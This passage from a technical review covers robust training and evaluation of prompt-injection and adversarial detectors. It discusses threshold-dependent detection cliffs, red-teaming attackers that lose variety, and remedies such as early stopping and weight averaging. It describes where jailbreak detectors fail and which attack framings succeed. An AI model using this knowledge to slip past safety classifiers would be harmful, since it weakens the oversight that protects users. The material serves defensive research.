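AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one. Suppose that every attack in a family scores higher than 94% of benign inputs and lower than the other 6%. AUROC is then 0.94, but a threshold with a 5% false positive rate lies above all the attacks' scores and catches none, while a threshold with a 7% false positive rate catches them all.

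Tehabsim and colleagues found nearly this pattern when they tested MTK on an attack that adds a suffix to a harmful request. With the language model Llama-2, AUROC was 0.942, and the detector caught 11.4% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4% but 100% at 7.6%. With Llama-3, AUROC was 0.918, and the detector caught only 0.2% of the attacks at a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives.

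On an iteration curve, a slight shift in scores between two checkpoints could make detection drop from 100% to 11%. If AUROC barely changes during such a drop, the detector still ranks most attacks above most benign inputs, and the problem is where the attack scores fall relative to the threshold. If AUROC drops too, the detector has become worse at telling attacks from benign inputs. Another detector in the same study had an AUROC of 0.090 on this attack with Llama-3. Lowering its threshold would not have fixed the problem, because it nearly always ranked the attacks below benign prompts.

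*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) deals with this by reporting detection at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% as well as AUROC. Plotting detection at several false positive rates over training can reveal a cliff like the one above.

The developer also has to decide whether the threshold stays fixed during training. A fixed threshold shows what users would experience if the new weights replaced the old ones. A threshold recalibrated at every checkpoint to keep the false positive rate at 1% shows how well the detector can still separate the two classes. The benign curve should use the fixed threshold, because recalibration keeps that curve nearly flat and can hide damage to ordinary inputs.

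A detector looks better than it is when its threshold is chosen on attacks or benign inputs that later appear in the test. *Gate AI* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, in which a commercial detector uses one threshold for all benchmarks, chosen on held-out predictions under a cap on false positives. It also reports how much the threshold varies between splits of the data.

The benign data used to set the threshold also matter. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for a 5% false positive rate on 200 curated prompts. On prompts from real users, the rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. Chance error from using so few prompts to set the threshold could have raised the rate to about 9%, but not to 11.6% or more.

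*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger shift in detectors that learn only from safe examples and flag whatever looks unusual. On two new kinds of benign text, false positive rates ranged from 12% to 92%. The researchers then adjusted the scores using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new benign data, which lowered the rates to at most 4.1% without retraining the underlying representations. When a benign curve falls just as the incoming traffic changes, recalibration is therefore worth trying before retraining.

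### How often to measure, and when to raise an alarm

How often to measure accuracy depends on the type of failure. Gradual overfitting unfolds over many epochs, so one measurement per epoch is enough. Sudden overfitting needs checks at least every 100 batches, since the steep part of the fall in Pan's experiment lasted only about 75 batches. Detectors that developers retrain in rounds need a test after every round, even when the update contains no new attacks, because such updates can cause forgetting.

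Frequent checks can use few inputs. In one-step training with batches of 128, each update takes one gradient calculation per example for the attack and another for the weights. A PGD-10 test on 256 inputs takes about as much computation as ten updates, so testing every 100 batches adds roughly 10% to the training computation. The 95% interval for accuracy is about six points either way, which is too wide to detect a gradual decline but narrow enough to detect a fall from 45% to 10%. A larger test once per epoch can detect slower declines.

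It also helps to save the weights more often than you test them. If 40 checkpoints were saved between a good measurement and a bad one, a binary search over them locates a single lasting drop in about six tests.

An alarm that goes off whenever accuracy falls below its 95% interval will produce many false alarms. Even if the true accuracy never changes, 2.5% of measurements will be that low. Over 100 independent measurements, the probability of at least one false alarm is

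$$1 - 0.975^{100} \approx 92\%.$$

Requiring two such measurements in a row reduces the chance of at least one false alarm to about 6%. Alternatively, setting the alarm at three standard errors, or 4.7 points for 1,000 items at 50% accuracy, gives a 13% chance. Combining the two rules makes false alarms very rare. The second measurement has to use different test items, since repeating the first test would mostly repeat its errors.

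The starting level for these comparisons should be an average of several earlier measurements, because the highest one is probably too high. A developer should also choose the rule before training starts, to avoid the temptation to pick one that makes the latest dip in the curve look harmless.

A defensible policy would use separate alarms for fresh attacks, each held-out family and benign inputs, because an average can stay level while performance on one of them collapses. Pal and colleagues apply a similar principle when updating Uber's guardrail. A new version must meet preset thresholds on three separate collections: clear-cut cases, adversarial cases and examples from live traffic. It then runs in "shadow mode", classifying real messages without blocking any, before it gradually takes over.

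Live traffic has no correct labels, so a rising block rate could mean more attacks, more false alarms or a change in what people ask for. Pal and colleagues treat such changes, and disagreements between the guardrail's old and new versions, as reasons to investigate, not as error rates. To estimate errors, they have a stronger model label sampled messages without access to the guardrail's decisions. Reviewers then check the cases where the model and the guardrail disagree, and a sample of those where they agree, since both could have missed the same attack.

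## Which methods prevent a collapse, and what do they cost?

No single method prevents every kind of collapse, because the causes differ. Regenerating attacks during training keeps them up to date with the changing model. Early stopping limits gradual overfitting, and better one-step attacks help against sudden overfitting. The usual remedy for forgetting is to mix older data back into the training set. Most of the measurements below come from image classifiers, except for one study of detectors of adversarial images and two studies of attackers trained against a chat model.

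### Regenerating the attacks

To keep a detector's training attacks up to date, a developer can repeat these steps for every batch:

1. Take some benign inputs and an equal number of inputs to attack.
2. Hold the detector's weights still and run an attack of several steps against them.
3. Label the results "harmful", mix them with the benign inputs and update the detector.
4. Discard the attacks and compute new ones for the next batch.

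Metzen and colleagues (2017) trained a detector on regenerated attacks. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) introduced RADAR, which uses a stronger attack that must fool both an image classifier and a detector at once. A change that helps fool one network can make the other harder to fool, so each step targets one network at a time. While the classifier is still right, each step pushes it towards a mistake. Once it is wrong, the steps target the detector. Each step also leaves out any part of the change that would interfere with fooling the other network.

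Lapid and colleagues first trained six detectors for 20 epochs on PGD attacks aimed only at the classifier. The detectors recognised new attacks of this kind almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. They then fine-tuned the detectors for another 20 epochs on attacks regenerated against both the classifier and the detector. The table shows average results under attacks on both networks, with success rates at a 5% false positive rate.

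| Images | AUROC before | AUROC after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 84% | 1% |
| SVHN | 0.00 | 0.99 | 98% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 0.00 | 0.99 | 98% | 0% |

Before fine-tuning, the detectors usually ranked attacks below ordinary images, a reversal like the one in Rivas and Frank's income classifier. Fine-tuning on regenerated attacks removed this reversal.

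These results may somewhat overstate how robust the detectors are. After fine-tuning, the attacks stopped making progress within a few steps, which Lapid and colleagues interpret as robustness. Masked gradients would have the same effect, because all the attacks in their tests follow gradients. An attack that doesn't use gradients would help distinguish the two. The detectors also trained on changes of up to 16/255 per pixel, and at other limits up to 17% of attacks got through. Some detectors became slightly worse at recognising the original PGD attacks. For one ImageNet detector, AUROC on those attacks fell from 1.00 to 0.95, so it may help to keep some older attacks in the training data.

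The attack multiplies the computation needed to train the detector by roughly 100. Each attack ran for 100 steps and needed gradients from two networks at every step, or about 200 gradient calculations per attacked image. Updating the detector takes two, one for the attacked image and one for its benign counterpart. Lapid and colleagues don't report training times, but they used only 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to keep the experiment feasible.

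A ten-step attack on a single network takes much less time. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reports training an image classifier in 0.57 hours without attacks and in 2.34 hours with PGD-10, about four times as long.

For malware, generating the attacks can be the slowest step. AIMED needs 45 seconds per program, so regenerating a set of 1,500 attacks one at a time would take almost 19 hours. A developer could refresh such a set between rounds, or replace part of it at a time, but not regenerate it for every batch.

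### Keeping the attacks varied

A developer can train a language model to write attacks on a text detector. The model may then keep repeating a few that work, as the attacker in He et al. did with its two templates.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured this loss of variety in a 14-billion-parameter attacker. The defender was a small chat model, not a detector. In each of 12 rounds, Tava updated the attacker twice and the defender once. The attacker wrote 16 attacks for each harmful request. Training made the successful attacks more likely and the failed ones less likely, but the reward did not encourage variety.

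To measure variety, Tava converted each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, and computed the average distance $d_b$ between attacks written for the same request $b$. The share of variety that remains is

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained attacker})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained attacker})}.$$

After 12 rounds, retention was between 0.61 and 0.63 in all three runs. Over the same period, the share of requests where the first attack beat the original defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Anyone tracking only success rates would therefore have missed the problem. Attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical made up 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates and 63% in the last three.

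The size of the loss is uncertain because the test covered only 26 requests and Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results. The attacks also grew longer, which tends to bring them closer together on this measure. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, retention was between 0.68 and 0.72.

A second paper, Tava's *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), looks for the cause. If the attacker were narrowing because the defender kept blocking its other options, freezing the defender should have prevented the loss. It didn't:

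| Training | Retention after 12 attacker updates | After 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models updated | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Defender frozen | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Both updated, attacker's learning rate halved | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The reward is the likelier cause. A new attack succeeded 13 to 14 percentage points more often if the most similar attack from the previous update had also succeeded, so a reward for success alone favours copying earlier attacks. By the end, more than 80% of the training attacks in the first two runs began with the same four words.

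Halving the learning rate mostly delayed the loss. The slower attacker was also less successful. When 40% to 50% of their attacks worked, the slower attacker's retention averaged 0.75 and the faster attacker's averaged 0.93. There was only one run of each, so the differences could partly be chance.

Tava did not test a remedy. An obvious one to try is rewarding attacks for being unlike earlier ones, as several published attack generators do. Restarting the attacker from scratch in each round, as McFadden and colleagues did for Android malware, might also help. In either case, it's worth measuring the distance between attacks as well as their success rate.

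### Early stopping

Early stopping keeps the weights from the point in training when validation accuracy was highest. It mainly addresses gradual overfitting, but it can also salvage a run that later collapses suddenly. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, generated new adversarial examples from them as the network changed, and used the results to choose a checkpoint. That checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, close to the run's lowest of 46.7%.

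They also tried several standard remedies for overfitting. Two penalise large weights. Cutout blanks out a random patch of each image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. The last adds the 500,000 extra images mentioned earlier.

| Remedy | Robust test error at the end | Lowest during training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 53.0% | 48.6% |
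| Penalty on squared weights | 55.2% | 46.4% |
| Cutout | 48.8% | 46.7% |
| Mixup | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Extra images | 47.1% | 40.2% |

None of the alternatives beat early stopping when training ran to the end. Combining early stopping with cutout, mixup or a weight penalty would have gained at most 0.4 points. Only the extra images made a substantial difference, but the error fluctuated so much that this required choosing the epoch well.

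Early stopping may also explain some of the apparent progress in training methods. TRADES, an alternative to PGD training, had a published robust error of 43.4%. Under the same attack, Rice and colleagues reached 42.3% with ordinary PGD training and early stopping. When they trained a network with TRADES to the end, its robust error rose from a low of 44.1% to 50.6%.

Validation adds little computation to PGD training. Attacking 1,000 validation images with PGD-10 takes about 10,000 gradient calculations, while one epoch of PGD-10 training on the other 49,000 images takes about 539,000. Validating once per epoch adds roughly 2%. The share is higher when the training attack takes less computation or when each validation attack requires many attempts by a language model.

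The validation attacks have to be fresh. In the two-feature worked example, detection of the stored attack reaches 100% and stays there, so a developer who watched only that curve would see no reason to stop training. Early stopping also can't add robustness the network hasn't yet learned. In *FastAT Benchmark*, which selects the best checkpoint of every run, plain FGSM training reached 37.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the best one-step methods reached about 50%.

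### Averaging the weights

A weight average smooths out the path that training takes. After each batch, the developer updates the average $\bar w$ using the current weights $w$:

$$\bar w \leftarrow \tau\,\bar w + (1-\tau)\,w.$$

With $\tau = 0.9995$, a common choice, the averaged weights mostly reflect the last 2,000 or so batches, or about five epochs on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 128. Averaging requires memory for a second copy of the weights but hardly any computation.

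Averaging helps with gradual overfitting, and the gain can be large. In *FastAT Benchmark*, PGD training reached 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack without averaging and 50.5% with it, for 1% more training time. Both figures come from the best checkpoint, so averaging did more than prevent a late decline. But the two versions may have differed in other ways, because the benchmark describes averaging as standard for all its methods.

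Averaging the weights often only delays sudden overfitting. Pan examined the benchmark's training curves for 11 CIFAR-10 runs in which the current weights had collapsed. The averaged weights lasted to the end of training in seven runs and collapsed six to 24 epochs after the current weights in the other four. On CIFAR-100, the averaged weights collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could examine, sometimes after a single epoch.

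Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which store the typical range of the network's internal signals. These stored ranges may not suit the averaged weights. Pan's averaged networks performed no better than chance until Pan recomputed the ranges on 4,096 training images. Someone who skipped this step could wrongly conclude that the averaged networks' accuracy had collapsed too.

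### Resetting to the average

If the average is still robust when the current weights collapse, training can go back to it. Pan calls this rule a "guard", though it has nothing to do with the guard models that screen prompts. After each epoch $t$, Pan measures accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 validation images, $p_t$, and compares it with the best value so far:

$$g_t = \max_{s \le t} p_s - p_t.$$

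If $g_t$ exceeds eight percentage points, the average replaces the current weights. Pan allows at most five resets per run, at least three epochs apart.

The threshold comes from earlier runs. Over 600 healthy epochs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, whereas the first bad epoch of every collapse showed a drop of at least 9.6 points. Setting the threshold too high can ruin a run. With a threshold of eight points, one run ended with 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of ten, it reset one epoch later, after the average had begun to deteriorate, and ended with 7.9%. A low threshold is much safer. At three points, the rule caused several unnecessary resets, but accuracy still ended between 49.9% and 50.5%.

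Pan designed a one-step training method to go with the rule. The method starts its attacks from random points and penalises the network if its outputs for the original and attacked versions of an image differ. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, compared with none of four with resets. The runs with resets had an average accuracy of 50.45% under AutoAttack.

None of the four runs with the rule collapsed, but this is weak evidence for the rule because only one of them needed any resets. One of the random seeds that had collapsed without the rule survived with it without a reset, so the rule can't have saved that run. Pan notes that small changes to the training program can alter its random numbers and thus which runs collapse. Pan also calculates that four successes in a row are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The run that needed resets is better evidence,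 since Pan also rescued it by resetting at a fixed epoch.

The rule can miss a collapse altogether. In one run without resets, validation accuracy under PGD-10 stayed at 59%, but test accuracy fell to 25.6% under PGD-50 and below 8% under AutoAttack. Pan attributes this to the network memorising the validation data. The validation attack may also have been too weak, since it took ten steps and the PGD test attack took 50. Occasionally validating with a stronger attack would help to distinguish these explanations.

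Resets don't help plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights drift along with the current ones, so each reset returns the network to weights that are also getting worse. Accuracy under AutoAttack ended at 38.3%, about the same as the benchmark's result without resets. When Pan removed the limits on resetting, the rule triggered 68 resets in 100 epochs and the result was no better.

The resets add no computation if the developer already validates every epoch. Pan's training method adds some because it runs three forward passes per batch instead of two. A run with this method took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest one-step alternatives and about two hours for PGD training.

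### Better one-step attacks

Most fixes for sudden overfitting change the attack or the loss. Four examples from *FastAT Benchmark* show how much their costs differ:

- N-FGSM starts from larger random noise and doesn't clip the result back to the usual limit.
- GradAlign penalises the network when the gradients at neighbouring inputs point in different directions.
- LIET keeps information about the correct label out of the attack.
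- NuAT penalises differences between the outputs for original and attacked images across a whole batch.

The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The figures for Pan's method come from Pan's own tests, which follow the same protocol.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Training time, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 33 minutes |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 32 minutes |
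| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 94 minutes |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 43 minutes |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 49 minutes |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.5% | 27.2% | 63 minutes |
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 116 minutes |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 117 minutes |

LIET comes close to the best PGD result in little more than a third of the time. GradAlign takes over twice as long as LIET and does worse on both datasets. NuAT ranks near the top on CIFAR-10 but last on CIFAR-100, so results on one dataset aren't enough to choose a method. Pan's method also did poorly on CIFAR-100 when one penalty was kept at its CIFAR-10 strength. Accuracy was only 11.2%, so Pan had to tune the penalties for each dataset. The times in the table don't include this tuning.

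Teymourian and colleagues designed their method, SORA, to work with the same settings everywhere. It adjusts the attack's step size to the shape of the loss. Let $g$ be the loss gradient before the attack's step and $g'$ the gradient after it. SORA keeps a running average $v$ of

$$\frac{\mathrm{sgn}(g)\cdot g'}{\lVert g\rVert_1}$$

and sets the largest step for the next batch to

$$\alpha^* = \min\Big(\alpha_{\max},\; \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\Big).$$

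If the loss rises in a straight line, the two gradients are equal, $v$ is 1 and the attack can take the largest step allowed, 16/255. If the loss curves, $v$ falls and so does the limit, to about 10/255 at $v = 0.5$ and about 5/255 at $v = 0$ (with $\alpha_0 = 0.02$, the value used in the experiments). The attack then uses a random step between zero and this limit for each colour value of each pixel. Training already computes both gradients, so the adjustment adds almost no computation.

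The benefit depended heavily on the data. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest step almost throughout. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, it kept adjusting the step and reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM reached 1.9%. The gap was smaller on 100 classes of ImageNet, where SORA reached 18.6% and N-FGSM 15.5%. A test of SORA's components on PathMNIST showed that adapting the step mattered much more than randomising it. Replacing the random steps with fixed ones lowered accuracy under PGD-10 only from 45.6% to 45.4%, while removing the adaptive limit lowered it to 17.2%.

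You and Lee leave the attack alone and change the loss. Let $f(x)$ be the network's raw outputs, one per class, and let $\Delta = f(x+\delta) - f(x)$ be how far an attack $\delta$ moves them. The usual loss can't curve too sharply as these outputs change, which gives the upper bound

$$L(f(x+\delta)) \;\le\; L(f(x)) + \Delta^{\top}\nabla_f L(f(x)) + \tfrac14\lVert\Delta\rVert^2.$$

Training minimises the right-hand side, so it penalises large movements in the outputs even when the network still gives the right answer. You and Lee added this loss to several existing methods on CIFAR-10:

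| Training attack | AutoAttack accuracy, usual loss | AutoAttack accuracy, upper bound | Hours, usual loss | Hours, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start | 43.3% | 38.5% | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| N-FGSM | 45.2% | 47.0% | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| GradAlign | 45.8% | 47.3% | 3.02 | 3.27 |
| PGD-10 | 48.3% | 49.9% | 2.34 | 2.64 |

Training with N-FGSM and the new loss came within about 1.3 points of the accuracy of ordinary PGD-10 training and took less than a third of the time. The new loss made results worse when combined with randomly started FGSM, and accuracy on unattacked images also fell, from 84.3% to 71.1%. The bound applies only to the particular change $\delta$ that the attack finds, so a low bound doesn't rule out harmful changes that a weak attack misses. You and Lee similarly suggest that smoothing the loss around poor attacks can do harm.

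Mehouachi and Jabari change the shape of the attack. For a gradient $g$, their one-step change is

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(g)\left(\frac{|g|}{\lVert g\rVert_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1,$$

with the power applied to each pixel value separately. At $p = 2$, each pixel moves in proportion to its gradient. As $p$ grows, the movements become more equal, until the attack turns into FGSM. In their experiments with fixed values, $p$ of 32 or more only delayed the collapse, while lower values prevented it but gave less robustness.

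Mehouachi and Jabari adjust $p$ during training according to $(\lVert g\rVert_1/\lVert g\rVert_2)^2$, which estimates how many pixel values contribute meaningfully to the gradient $g$. It equals 30 for a gradient spread evenly over 30 values. When the estimate is low, the method lowers $p$ so that the attack no longer makes large changes to pixels that hardly affect the loss. They report competitive robustness without added noise or penalties.

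A developer of a neural malware or text detector can't adopt the best-performing method from these comparisons as is. The methods assume that an attacker can change every input value slightly, but this isn't true of a program that must still run or a sentence that must still make sense.

### If you have only a small stored set

Suppose a developer has 2,000 stored attacks, 250 from each of eight families, and cannot make more. The following procedure is a reasonable substitute for the remedies that need new attacks, but some of its steps rest on inference.

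1. Split the attacks by family before paraphrasing or otherwise multiplying them. For example, train on five families, use two to decide when to stop and keep one for a single final test. The evidence for splitting this way is good, since Fomin and Rahman and Tajdari both found that detectors did worse on sources or families missing from their training data.

2. Mix benign inputs into every part of the split. AdaptiveGuard's results after training only on attacks support this step. Some benign inputs should have the same format or disguise as the attacks, as in Qi and colleagues' training. They didn't measure how much that choice helped, so this detail is partly an inference.

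3. Start from a detector that already works, if one exists, and train only a small set of added weights. AdaptiveGuard's comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning supports this, but it is a single study with a coarse measure of damage.

4. Limit the number of passes through the data. One to three is a cautious start, with several tests during each pass. This is an inference from the theory of memorisation and from Sheikh's experiments with a language model. None of the studies here compared different numbers of passes for a detector trained on stored attacks.

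5. Stop according to the held-out families. At each checkpoint, take the lower of the two families' detection rates at a fixed false positive rate, and look for the checkpoint where this figure is highest. This too is an inference. Rice and colleagues showed that early stopping works with fresh attacks of the training kind, which is a different test.

6. Run the final test once, on the family that played no part in training or stopping. This prevents the choice of checkpoint from inflating the result, for the statistical reasons given earlier.

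With 250 attacks in a family, the 95% interval around a 50% detection rate extends about six points either way, so a peak of two or three points could easily be chance. It therefore makes sense to choose the earliest checkpoint within the margin of error of the best one, because it has had less time to learn features specific to the stored attacks.

This procedure takes little computation but leaves less data for training, because three of the eight families are held out. Retraining later on all eight families for the same number of passes would probably broaden the detector's coverage, but it would leave no held-out family to check whether the stopping point was still right.

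Weight averaging takes little compute, so it is also worth trying, but it is unlikely to solve the problem of stale attacks. In the two-feature example, training always pushes the weight in the same direction, so the average would follow it with a delay, much as Pan's average did in plain FGSM training.

The held-out families are also stored attacks, so a detector can catch all of them and still fail against an attacker who adapts to it. The developer should therefore treat the final detection rate as an upper bound. Even a few dozen attempts by an outside tester who can query the finished detector would provide information that the stored set can't.
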